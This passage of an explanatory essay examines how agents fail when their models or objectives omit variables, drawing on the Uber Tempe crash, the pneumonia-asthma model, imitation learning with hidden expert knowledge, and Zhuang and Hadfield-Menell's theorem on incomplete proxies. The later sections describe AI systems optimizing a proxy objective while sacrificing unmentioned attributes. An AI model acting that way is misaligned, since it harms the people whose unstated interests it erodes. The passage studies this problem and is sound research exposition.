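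As expected, the bound guarantees nothing in the rug example. Payoffs run from −100 to 10, so on a scale from 0 to 1, pushing is worth 1 on boards and 0 on a rug. This is the largest possible difference, so the bound allows any loss. The robot trained on bare floors loses almost the maximum when it meets a rug. It gets −100 instead of 6, a loss of 0.96 on the same scale.

To use any of these results, somebody has to compare the two states before merging them, which requires a more detailed model than the agent's own. A human usually has to supply the knowledge of what an agent can ignore, according to *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. A designer who never thought of rugs has merged the two floors without comparing them, so although the inequality still holds for that robot, nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$.

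### When memory helps

An agent that cannot tell two situations apart by their current descriptions might still do so using what happened earlier. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, define a policy as a rule that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Practical agents usually keep only part of this history. For example, a simplified version of DQN, a program that learned to play arcade games from screen images, uses a fixed number of recent observations. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation.

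*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how badly memoryless policies can do. Its example has two states that look the same to the agent and two actions, A and B. In the first state, B earns a reward of $R$ and takes the agent to the second state, while A earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. In the second state, A earns $R$ and takes the agent back to the first, while B earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is.

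An agent that could distinguish the states would earn $R$ at every step. A memoryless agent that always chooses the same action earns $R$ at most once and $-R$ from then on. The difference in total discounted reward is

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

This loss grows without limit as $R$ grows, so merging just two states can lower the agent's total reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The loss is also large relative to the range of possible totals, so it isn't only a result of choosing large rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is 90% of the difference between the best and worst possible totals.

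With $R$ set to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.9, the best possible total is 10. An agent that always repeats one action gets at most −8, while one that chooses by coin toss at each step can expect 0. The best memoryless policy may therefore have to be random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Randomness doesn't help the robot with the rug, because each run is a separate decision and any mixture of −1 and 6 averages less than 6.

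If the agent alternates between A and B, it gets at least 8. Its first action may be wrong, but every later one is right, because A always leads to the first state and B always leads to the second, wherever the agent began. The agent can therefore work out which state it is in by remembering only its last action, even though its description of the present situation doesn't distinguish the two states.

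Singh and colleagues also found that there may be no single best memoryless policy. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state. When the model merges states, a change that raises the agent's expected reward after one observation can lower it after another, so the designer has to decide which observation matters more.

These examples are constructed, and they don't show how often merging does this much harm. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many problems where agents lack full information. But finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

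Memory helps only if the robot's history contains some information about the omitted variable. Suppose the owners decide at random before each run whether to put the rug down, and nothing the robot records depends on the floor. The probability of a rug is then 10% after every possible history, so pushing is always worth −1, and even a perfect memory cannot raise the robot's average above 6.

If the owners leave the rug in one place for weeks and complain when it gets dirty, yesterday's complaint is good evidence that the rug is in the way today. After a long run of pushes without a complaint, the probability of a rug might fall below 3.6%, and pushing would then be the right choice. But the robot would need records of the complaints. It would learn nothing about the rug from years of records of its own square and the box's square, unless boxes slide more slowly over rugs and the delay shows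 up in the positions.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

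The vehicle had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For example, the software usually gave an object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

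Two features of this design made the predictions fragile. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
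|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
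| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had tracked her across the road, but each time the software changed her class, it described her in the same way as an object that had just appeared. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software took her for a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the manoeuvre was no longer possible.

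Unlike the robot that has never had any information about rugs, the software had a class for pedestrians and a record of her positions that clearly showed where she was going. It treated a person walking across the road the same as a stationary object because it discarded that record. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. At its speed of 44.8 mph, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within the system's own braking limits.

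The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their measured movement and only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB notes that people regularly cross streets outside crosswalks, so this was a serious gap. The gap probably didn't decide the outcome in Tempe, because the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

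A built-in delay took up most of the remaining time. When the system detected an emergency, it did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

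Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the class changes, and so that it brakes hard even if this would only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber changed several things, its estimate doesn't show how much difference the position record alone would have made.

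The NTSB did not name the software as the probable cause of the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The board listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against their becoming complacent about the automation
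- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board regarded the software's trouble classifying the woman and predicting her path as an expected limitation of a system still under development, but it criticized Uber for not managing the risk this created.

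## What an agent learns when a variable is missing

People repaired Uber's software after studying the crash, but an agent that has to learn from its own experience records that experience using only the variables it already has.

Suppose the box-pushing robot gets a sensor that reports any damage after each push, but still has no variable for the floor. As before, a rug is in the way on 10% of runs, and a push over it always causes damage. The robot assumes that every push has the same unknown chance of causing damage, and its designer has it push 10,000 times to find out what that chance is. If 1,000 pushes cause damage, it estimates the chance at 10%, with a standard error of

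$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 percentage points. The true chance is 0 on bare boards and 1 on a rug, so the estimate was wrong for every push the robot made. Another 30,000 pushes would halve the standard error and leave the estimate at about 10%. The figure is a good one for owners who want to budget for cleaning, but it gives the robot no help in deciding when to push.

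### Learning from a fixed set of hypotheses

Most learning methods for agents use data to refine a probability distribution over a fixed set of hypotheses, as Innes and Lascarides point out. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. After data $D$, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

Each of the robot's hypotheses is a single number $\theta$, the chance that a push causes damage. Any hypothesis outside this set, such as "the chance of damage depends on the floor", starts with a probability of zero and stays there, because updating on evidence only multiplies that probability.

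A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the true process. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied how an agent's beliefs change in that case as data accumulate. Under certain conditions, nearly all the probability ends up on a limited set of hypotheses. That set depends on the model, the hypotheses the agent allowed at the start, and the real distribution of the data.

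These are the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $P_0$ is the true distribution of an observation $x$ and $P$ is a hypothesis about it, the divergence is

$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_x P_0(x) \log \frac{P_0(x)}{P(x)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $P$ gives lower probability to things that really happen. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove, for independent observations from the same source and under further conditions, that belief concentrates around

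$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} D(P_0 \,\|\, P)$$

where $P$ ranges over the hypotheses in the model. The reason is easiest to see with two hypotheses, $P_1$ and $P_2$, that start out equally probable. After $n$ observations, the logarithm of the odds in favour of $P_1$ is roughly

$$n\,\big[D(P_0 \,\|\, P_2) - D(P_0 \,\|\, P_1)\big]$$

Even a slight advantage for $P_1$ therefore becomes near-certainty if $n$ is large enough, whether or not $P_1$ is true.

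To apply this to the robot, count the floor and the result of the push together as one observation. Give every hypothesis the correct frequency of rugs, but the same chance of damage $\theta$ on both floors. The divergence is then

$$0.9 \log \frac{1}{1-\theta} + 0.1 \log \frac{1}{\theta}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is lowest at $\theta = 0.1$, where it is about 0.325. More data will bring the robot closer to this minimum, but only a model with a separate chance of damage for each floor could reach zero. At $\theta = 0.05$ the divergence is only slightly higher, about 0.346, but after 10,000 pushes, 1,000 of them damaging, the odds in favour of 10% over 5% are more than $10^{89}$ to one.

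The robot cannot calculate the 0.325 because it never observes the floor. If the owners decide at random before each run whether to put the rug down, the damage reports look exactly as they would if every run had a 10% chance of damage. The robot's model describes those reports correctly and is misspecified only as a description of floors and damage together.

Beliefs in a misspecified model may also never settle. Berk found that several hypotheses can tie for closest to the truth, and that probability need not then converge on one of them. His *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which it does. For an example where it doesn't, suppose a rug is in the way on half of all runs, and the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of damage is 1/4 or that it is 3/4. Both are equally far from the truth. Each damaging push triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each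 clean push divides them by three. After 10,000 pushes, the numbers of damaging and clean pushes will typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds near $3^{100}$ to one in favour of one hypothesis or the other. The robot is almost always nearly certain of one hypothesis, but if it continues for long enough it will switch between them again and again.

### Why the agent does not ask

A person who kept dirtying a rug would look at the floor. Whether an agent that plans by expected reward does so depends on the value of information, which is how much more reward the agent expects if it learns the value of $Y$ before it acts:

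$$\mathrm{VOI}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_Y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(R \mid a, Y)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(R \mid a)$$

As with the second picture in the earlier example, no report on the floor can change this robot's predictions, so the two terms are equal and the value is zero under its model. With the payoffs from that example, knowing the floor would be worth up to 3.6 per run, but the robot would not give up even 0.01 to learn it.

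A planner that weighs the value of experiments has reason to experiment only where it is uncertain. After 10,000 pushes, this robot has almost no uncertainty left about $\theta$, so it has little reason to keep experimenting with pushing. If it now plans for reward, it will take the detour every time and collect no more evidence about pushing. A designer can make it ask a person for advice at regular intervals, but it then asks because the designer required it, not because its own calculation favored asking.

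People can also overlook a variable when they have the data. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein reported in 2014 on a field study of Indonesian seaweed farmers who overlooked the size of the pods they planted. The farmers could see how big the pods were, so they were like a robot that stores its camera images but never uses them. Someone who does not think size matters has no reason to compare it with the harvest.

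### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The robot's estimate is at least correct on average, but a model can get the direction of an effect wrong when it omits something people did in response to a variable it includes.

Researchers in the United States wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The database had more than 250 items of clinical information per patient, and medical experts selected 46 variables that they thought might be related to death from pneumonia. These covered the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not treatment.

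The researchers built models with eight methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and a program that learns if-then rules. They trained the models on data from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the test patients died, but among the roughly 30% that each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

But every patient in the data was in hospital, so the records could not show what would have happened at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that anyone wanting to use such predictions would first have to validate them carefully, preferably in randomized trials.

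*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that the rule-learning program in that study, which Caruana had worked on, had learned from one dataset that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

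Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a pneumonia patient with asthma has a 5% chance of dying in intensive care and a 20% chance without it, and doctors send 95% of these patients to intensive care. The death rate in the records is

$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 5.75\%$$

The death rate for patients with asthma is about half the average for all patients. If a hospital took this low rate as a reason to stop giving them intensive care, their death rate would rise to 20%. Mixing up the effects of two causes, here asthma and the care it prompts, is called confounding.

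More records from the same hospitals would only confirm the rule. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that rated asthma as protective would tend to score better for it. Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed data on the 14,199 patients with a newer method and found the same pattern. That method was also the most accurate of the five they compared, scoring 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. These scores are the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

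The new method adds up a separate score for each variable or pair of variables, so a doctor can inspect the score for asthma and change it. Researchers in the 1990s project could not do this with their neural networks. The networks had scored 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. Although they knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns, for instance about pregnant women, that nobody would be able to find. The new model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these were two more such patterns.

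Adding a variable for intensive care might not have solved the problem. If almost every patient with asthma received intensive care, the data would contain very few examples of what happens without it. Hospitals could collect more by withholding intensive care at random, but that would usually be unethical.

The same records contain a less obvious trace of a missing variable. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database used zero both for normal results and for results that the medical record did not mention. The 2015 model gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who seemed healthy. If so, the zero partly recorded a doctor's impression of the patient, which was not among the 46 variables. The zero would stop being useful if hospitals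 began to test everyone.

In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana still called this a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die if hospitals carry on as they are. But he said it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A doctor making that decision needs to know what would happen if hospitals treated patients differently.

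### Imitating someone who could see more

An agent can run into the same trouble by learning from an expert. Suppose a woman steers the box-pushing robot while it records only her actions and the damage reports. She can see the floor, so she pushes on bare boards and takes the detour when there is a rug. In the robot's records, 90% of runs are pushes, 10% are detours, and no push has caused damage.

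If the robot then imitates her by choosing between the two actions in the same proportions, it will push the box over a rug on 9% of runs. It earns −0.3 on average, while she earned 9.6. It also predicts no damage each time it pushes. Her pushes were evidence that the floor was bare because she had looked, and the robot's model wrongly treats its own pushes as the same evidence.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this error with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system learns to predict the expert's choices and their results, but its data do not include the location of the prize. When it acts in the expert's place, the error develops as follows:

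1. The system does not know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random, say box 1.
2. It adds this choice to its record of the game, where it looks the same as a choice by the expert.
3. In the training data, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. The system therefore becomes certain that the prize is in box 1.
4. It predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half.

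It would have become just as certain about box 2. In symbols, the system calculates $P(\theta \mid a)$, the probability of arrangement $\theta$ given that the expert chose box $a$. It should calculate $P(\theta \mid do(a))$, where $do(a)$ means that something with no knowledge of $\theta$ brought about the choice. The two give different results:

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1 \qquad\qquad P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

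Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

The error can survive repeated evidence against it. In another example, an agent plays a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitates pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the agent pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, it should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if it treats the pull as the expert's, it first multiplies those odds by six, so a losing pull doubles them. In one published run, arm 1 was the best, but the agent pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. The agent settled on the best arm in one of three such runs. In three other runs, where it treated its own pulls correctly, it chose the best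 arm on 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the final five of each run. These six short runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains their results.

Ortega and colleagues note that more demonstrations would not help, even if they covered every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them.

Language models learn largely from text by people who knew things that the text does not state. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that the paper's author is called Maxwell. The guess then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. A person who wrote that name would probably have known it was correct, so the model may continue as if it were. This could explain some of the false statements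 that language models make, but neither paper tests it on a full-scale language model. Ortega and colleagues also expect the effect to be small when the agent's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

### Training on its own actions

An agent can correct the error if it trains on what happens when it acts itself. Let $o$ be what the expert saw and the agent cannot see. An agent that has learned only from the expert predicts result $s$ after action $a$ with probability

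$$\sum_o P(s \mid a, o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

The last factor is the mistake, because it treats the action as evidence about $o$. When the agent acts without seeing $o$, the two are independent. Douglas and colleagues prove that a model trained on the results of such actions learns

$$\sum_o P(s \mid a, o)\,P(o)$$

which is correct. In their main example, an expert trader can tell whether a share price is about to rise or fall and so always makes a profit. An imitator without this knowledge buys or sells at random and expects a profit every time. After training on its own trades, it expects a profit half the time. It has stopped overestimating its chances, but it trades no better than before.

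Douglas and colleagues showed the same thing with a small neural network that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from records of experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code were always the same, but the other five changed from game to game, so the network could not know them. In the records, the lock was open once the expert had flipped the last switches, and the network predicted success after its own flips too. The researchers measured the error in its predictions as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true chance that the lock was open and the predicted chance. Further training on the network's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced this error from 1.39 to 0.18, but accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Learning from the experts still helped, since a network trained only on random play reached 0.05%.

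This training would give the box-pushing robot the 10% estimate in place of its false belief that pushing is safe. The robot could then learn to take the detour every time, but it still could not match the woman who saw the floor.

The new data must include real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's guesses go back into its training text, the model will only confirm its own errors. They propose a different remedy, in which the agent acts and the expert then shows what she would have done in its place. This works only if the expert is available during training. Getting the same benefit from recorded demonstrations alone was an open problem when they wrote.

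### When prediction errors reveal the omission

A missing variable sometimes leaves a pattern in the data an agent records. Suppose the owners decide whether to put the rug down only once every 100 runs, and do so one time in ten. The robot would still estimate the chance of damage at about 10%, but the damage would come in long unbroken stretches. The robot would also underestimate its uncertainty if it treated each run as independent. It would calculate a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but the true figure would be 3 because it has seen only 100 separate periods.

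Innes and Lascarides describe the general form of this clue. If a missing variable persists over time, the states the agent observes may no longer satisfy the Markov property, and earlier observations then help to predict the next one. The clue can also be spatial. If the rug usually lies near the sofa, damage will be more common on some squares than others.

The robot cannot discover any of this by applying Bayes' rule, which only compares the hypotheses in its model with each other. Suppose that 1,000 of its first 10,000 pushes cause damage, and then 20 in a row do. Under the robot's model, such a run has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, yet it raises the estimated chance of damage only from 10% to 10.2%. The robot needs a separate test of whether any of its hypotheses fits the data, such as those described in a later section.

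Such a test can show that something is wrong without showing what it is, since a faulty damage sensor could produce the same long runs as a rug. A test can also miss a variable if the model attributes its effects to chance. A single dirty rug would contradict a model that ruled out damage altogether, but a model that gives damage a constant 10% chance can account for any number of dirty rugs if they occur at random.

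How soon the errors appear depends on what the agent does. The imitating trader predicts a profit every time, so its first loss is evidence against its model. The pneumonia model could stay accurate for years, as long as hospitals kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care. Its error would appear only after a hospital relied on it and treated some of these patients at home.

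## What happens to things the objective does not mention

Suppose the box-pushing robot gets a variable for the floor covering and learns exactly when a push will dirty the rug. If its objective still rewards only quick delivery, it will push the box over the rug as before, because the stain it now predicts doesn't count against the route.

The robot can therefore dirty the rug because of an error in its model or its objective. If only the objective is incomplete, designers can fix it by adding a penalty for the stain, but if the model has no variable for the stain, they must add one before they can write a penalty the robot can use.

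Adding a missing variable to the model without changing the objective can make the agent do more damage. Suppose boxes slide slightly faster over rugs than over boards. A robot with no variable for the floor crosses a rug only when one happens to be in its way, but a robot that can represent rugs and has no penalty for dirtying them will choose routes that cross them to save time.

Let $y$ stand for everything the objective mentions and $z$ for everything else. The robot scores each plan by some function $f(y)$, so two plans with the same $y$ score the same, however much they differ in $z$. If lowering $z$ allows even a tiny increase in $f(y)$, the robot prefers the plan with the lower $z$, no matter how far $z$ falls. Such a trade-off is likely when $y$ and $z$ depend on the same limited resource, such as time or money.

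### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this indifference is certain to do harm. Their model has four parts:

- The world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about. Her utility $U$ increases with each of them.
- A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which combinations are possible. $C$ also increases with each attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.
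- The person gives a robot a proxy objective, which is the objective she writes down, as distinct from what she wants. It increases with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than $L$.
- The robot changes the world gradually, and continues until the proxy reaches its highest possible value or grows without limit.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, which would let it raise something the proxy does mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state isn't necessarily bad.

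Their main theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must drive utility down. For every utility level $u$, the set of states that are possible and worth at least $u$ has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. The robot will then push utility down to any given level or below, whichever incomplete proxy it optimizes and by whatever method, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit while utility keeps returning to $u$ or above.

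A household robot makes a small example. Its owner cares about the speed of deliveries, $x$, and the condition of the floor, $y$, with zero as the ordinary level of each. More of one means less of the other, so $x + y \le 0$. Her utility is

$$U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

so each unit lost from either attribute doubles the harm from that attribute. The robot's objective is speed alone.

| Speed | Floor | Owner's utility |
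|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.3 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| 6 | −6 | −64 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,024 |

The robot starts in the top row and works its way down. At first the owner is glad to trade a spotless floor for faster deliveries. After the second row she loses more than she gains, but the proxy keeps rising.

Both conditions of the theorem matter here. If the floor could never get worse than −2, the robot would stop at a utility of −4.3, and the owner would still be better off than at the start. If her utility were $x + y$, it would stay at zero in every row, because she would value the extra speed as much as the lost care.

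Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system's objective is a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5, but it ends at 14.1, with those two at 7.07 and the others at zero.

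The paper presents this as a case of its main theorem, but the example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The system has no reason to do that, and the loss stays small.

### What would prevent the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove several remedies under the same conditions, with some further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

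If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But this constraint can be very restrictive. The household robot could do nothing, because it could not speed up without letting the floor get worse.

Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. On its own this guarantees nothing, because a robot might cause an enormous loss for a tiny gain before she could react. The best guarantee is then to switch it off immediately. The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as the proxy requires. She can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is

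$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

or the utility she gains for each unit of room an attribute takes up. Close to the current state, an increase in that proxy is a real improvement. In the top row of the table, speed is 64 times as sensitive as the floor, so it makes sense to reward speed alone. In the second row the two are equal, and the owner should stop the robot. It has to work slowly enough for her to notice when that happens.

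Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the person repeatedly sets a proxy containing the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all other attributes fixed, the world converges to the best possible state.

These remedies help a person who knows what she cares about but cannot put all of it into one objective. They help much less if the designer never thought of rugs. A robot cannot deliberately keep a rug's condition fixed without representing it in some way, and the designer cannot compare the sensitivity of an attribute she has not thought of.

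Employers have a similar problem, since no contract covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses this comparison to argue that gaps in reward functions are fundamental and not just the result of poor engineering. Human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts because they weigh the consequences of doing things their community considers wrong. The paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools for doing the same. Such a tool would still need some way to recognize when an action is one the community considers wrong.

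### Side effects that do not interfere with the task

A self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people beside the road. Saisubramanian and colleagues give this as an example of a negative side effect, an undesired effect of an agent's actions in addition to the intended one. If the objective is to minimize travel time, driving fast through the puddle is optimal.

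Their survey classifies side effects by seven properties:

| Property | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashing people matters, but missing a construction worker's hand signals is far more dangerous |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Whether the agent can do its task without it | Every road to the destination may have puddles |
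| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot often dirties rugs if they cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips may scratch the wall only 20% of the time |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot may have no variable for the stain |
| Exclusivity | Whether it prevents the task | A dirty rug does not stop the delivery |

Side effects that don't interfere with the task are especially hard to find during design, because a test of whether the box arrives will pass every time. Some appear only when the product reaches a new group of users. According to the survey, robot vacuum cleaners began catching the hair of people lying on the floor only after the product reached Asia. In one case in South Korea, a vacuum caught the hair of a woman who was asleep.

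Saisubramanian and colleagues also claim that side effects can occur even when the objective matches the user's goals. Their example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were instructed not to hit obstacles, as users wanted, but their software didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. Engineers later added it.

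The seagull example clearly shows that a good objective can fail because of a poor model. It is a less convincing example of a side effect, because a stationary car is failing at its main task. A better example would be a car whose objective penalizes splashing people but whose model does not predict that puddles splash.

The survey describes earlier work by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent learns a penalty from feedback. The agent then reduces side effects as a secondary goal, as long as this lowers its reward on the main task by no more than a fixed amount. In the rug example, where a push earns 10 for the delivery and a detour earns 6, the designer would have to allow a loss of at least 4 for the robot to take the detour.

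Feedback helps only if the robot can connect it to something in its model. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* points out that feedback methods assume the agent's state already has the features it needs. Without a variable for the floor, the robot could learn only an average penalty for pushing. The paper instead proposes that people change the environment, for example by moving the rug.

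### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence only of what the designer wants in the environment where she tested it.

In their model, the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The designer wants the weights $w^*$ but writes down $\tilde{w}$. The robot assumes that she is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

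$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

The average is over the paths a robot would take in training if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

If the training environment has no rugs, the designer's choice gives no evidence about whether she minds the robot crossing them. Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely values for crossing a rug, and crossing saves time worth 2. All three values would have led to the same behaviour in training, so they remain equally likely. On average, crossing is worth 2, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among its hypotheses, in which crossing is worth −8, so it goes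 around.

In tests on small maps, a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, while one that inferred a range of possible rewards avoided it.

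In a harder version, the designer forgot that lava might exist, and no feature identified it. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each kind of terrain. The reward was 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, the new method again avoided lava much better than the literal robot.

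In another version, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the robot planned using the classifier's output. All the methods did worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one square of lava as a target.

So the robot doesn't need a variable called "lava", but it does need some input that distinguishes lava from familiar ground. If lava and dirt have identical features, then

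$$w^\top\phi(\text{lava}) = w^\top\phi(\text{dirt})$$

for every possible $w$. The robot can be as uncertain as it likes about the weights, and as cautious as it likes in planning, but it will still treat lava as dirt.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that can distinguish types of terrain may lack the right variables to represent the true reward. If it recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three would probably not represent that reward well. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also has to solve planning problems as part of its inference, which limits it to simple environments.

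### Penalties for changing the environment

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting might instead tell the robot to change as little as possible. The robot then maximizes

$$R(s) - \lambda\, d\big(\phi(s), \phi(b)\big)$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the model's description of the current state, $b$ is a baseline such as the starting state or what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, $d$ measures the difference, and $\lambda$ sets how much it matters.

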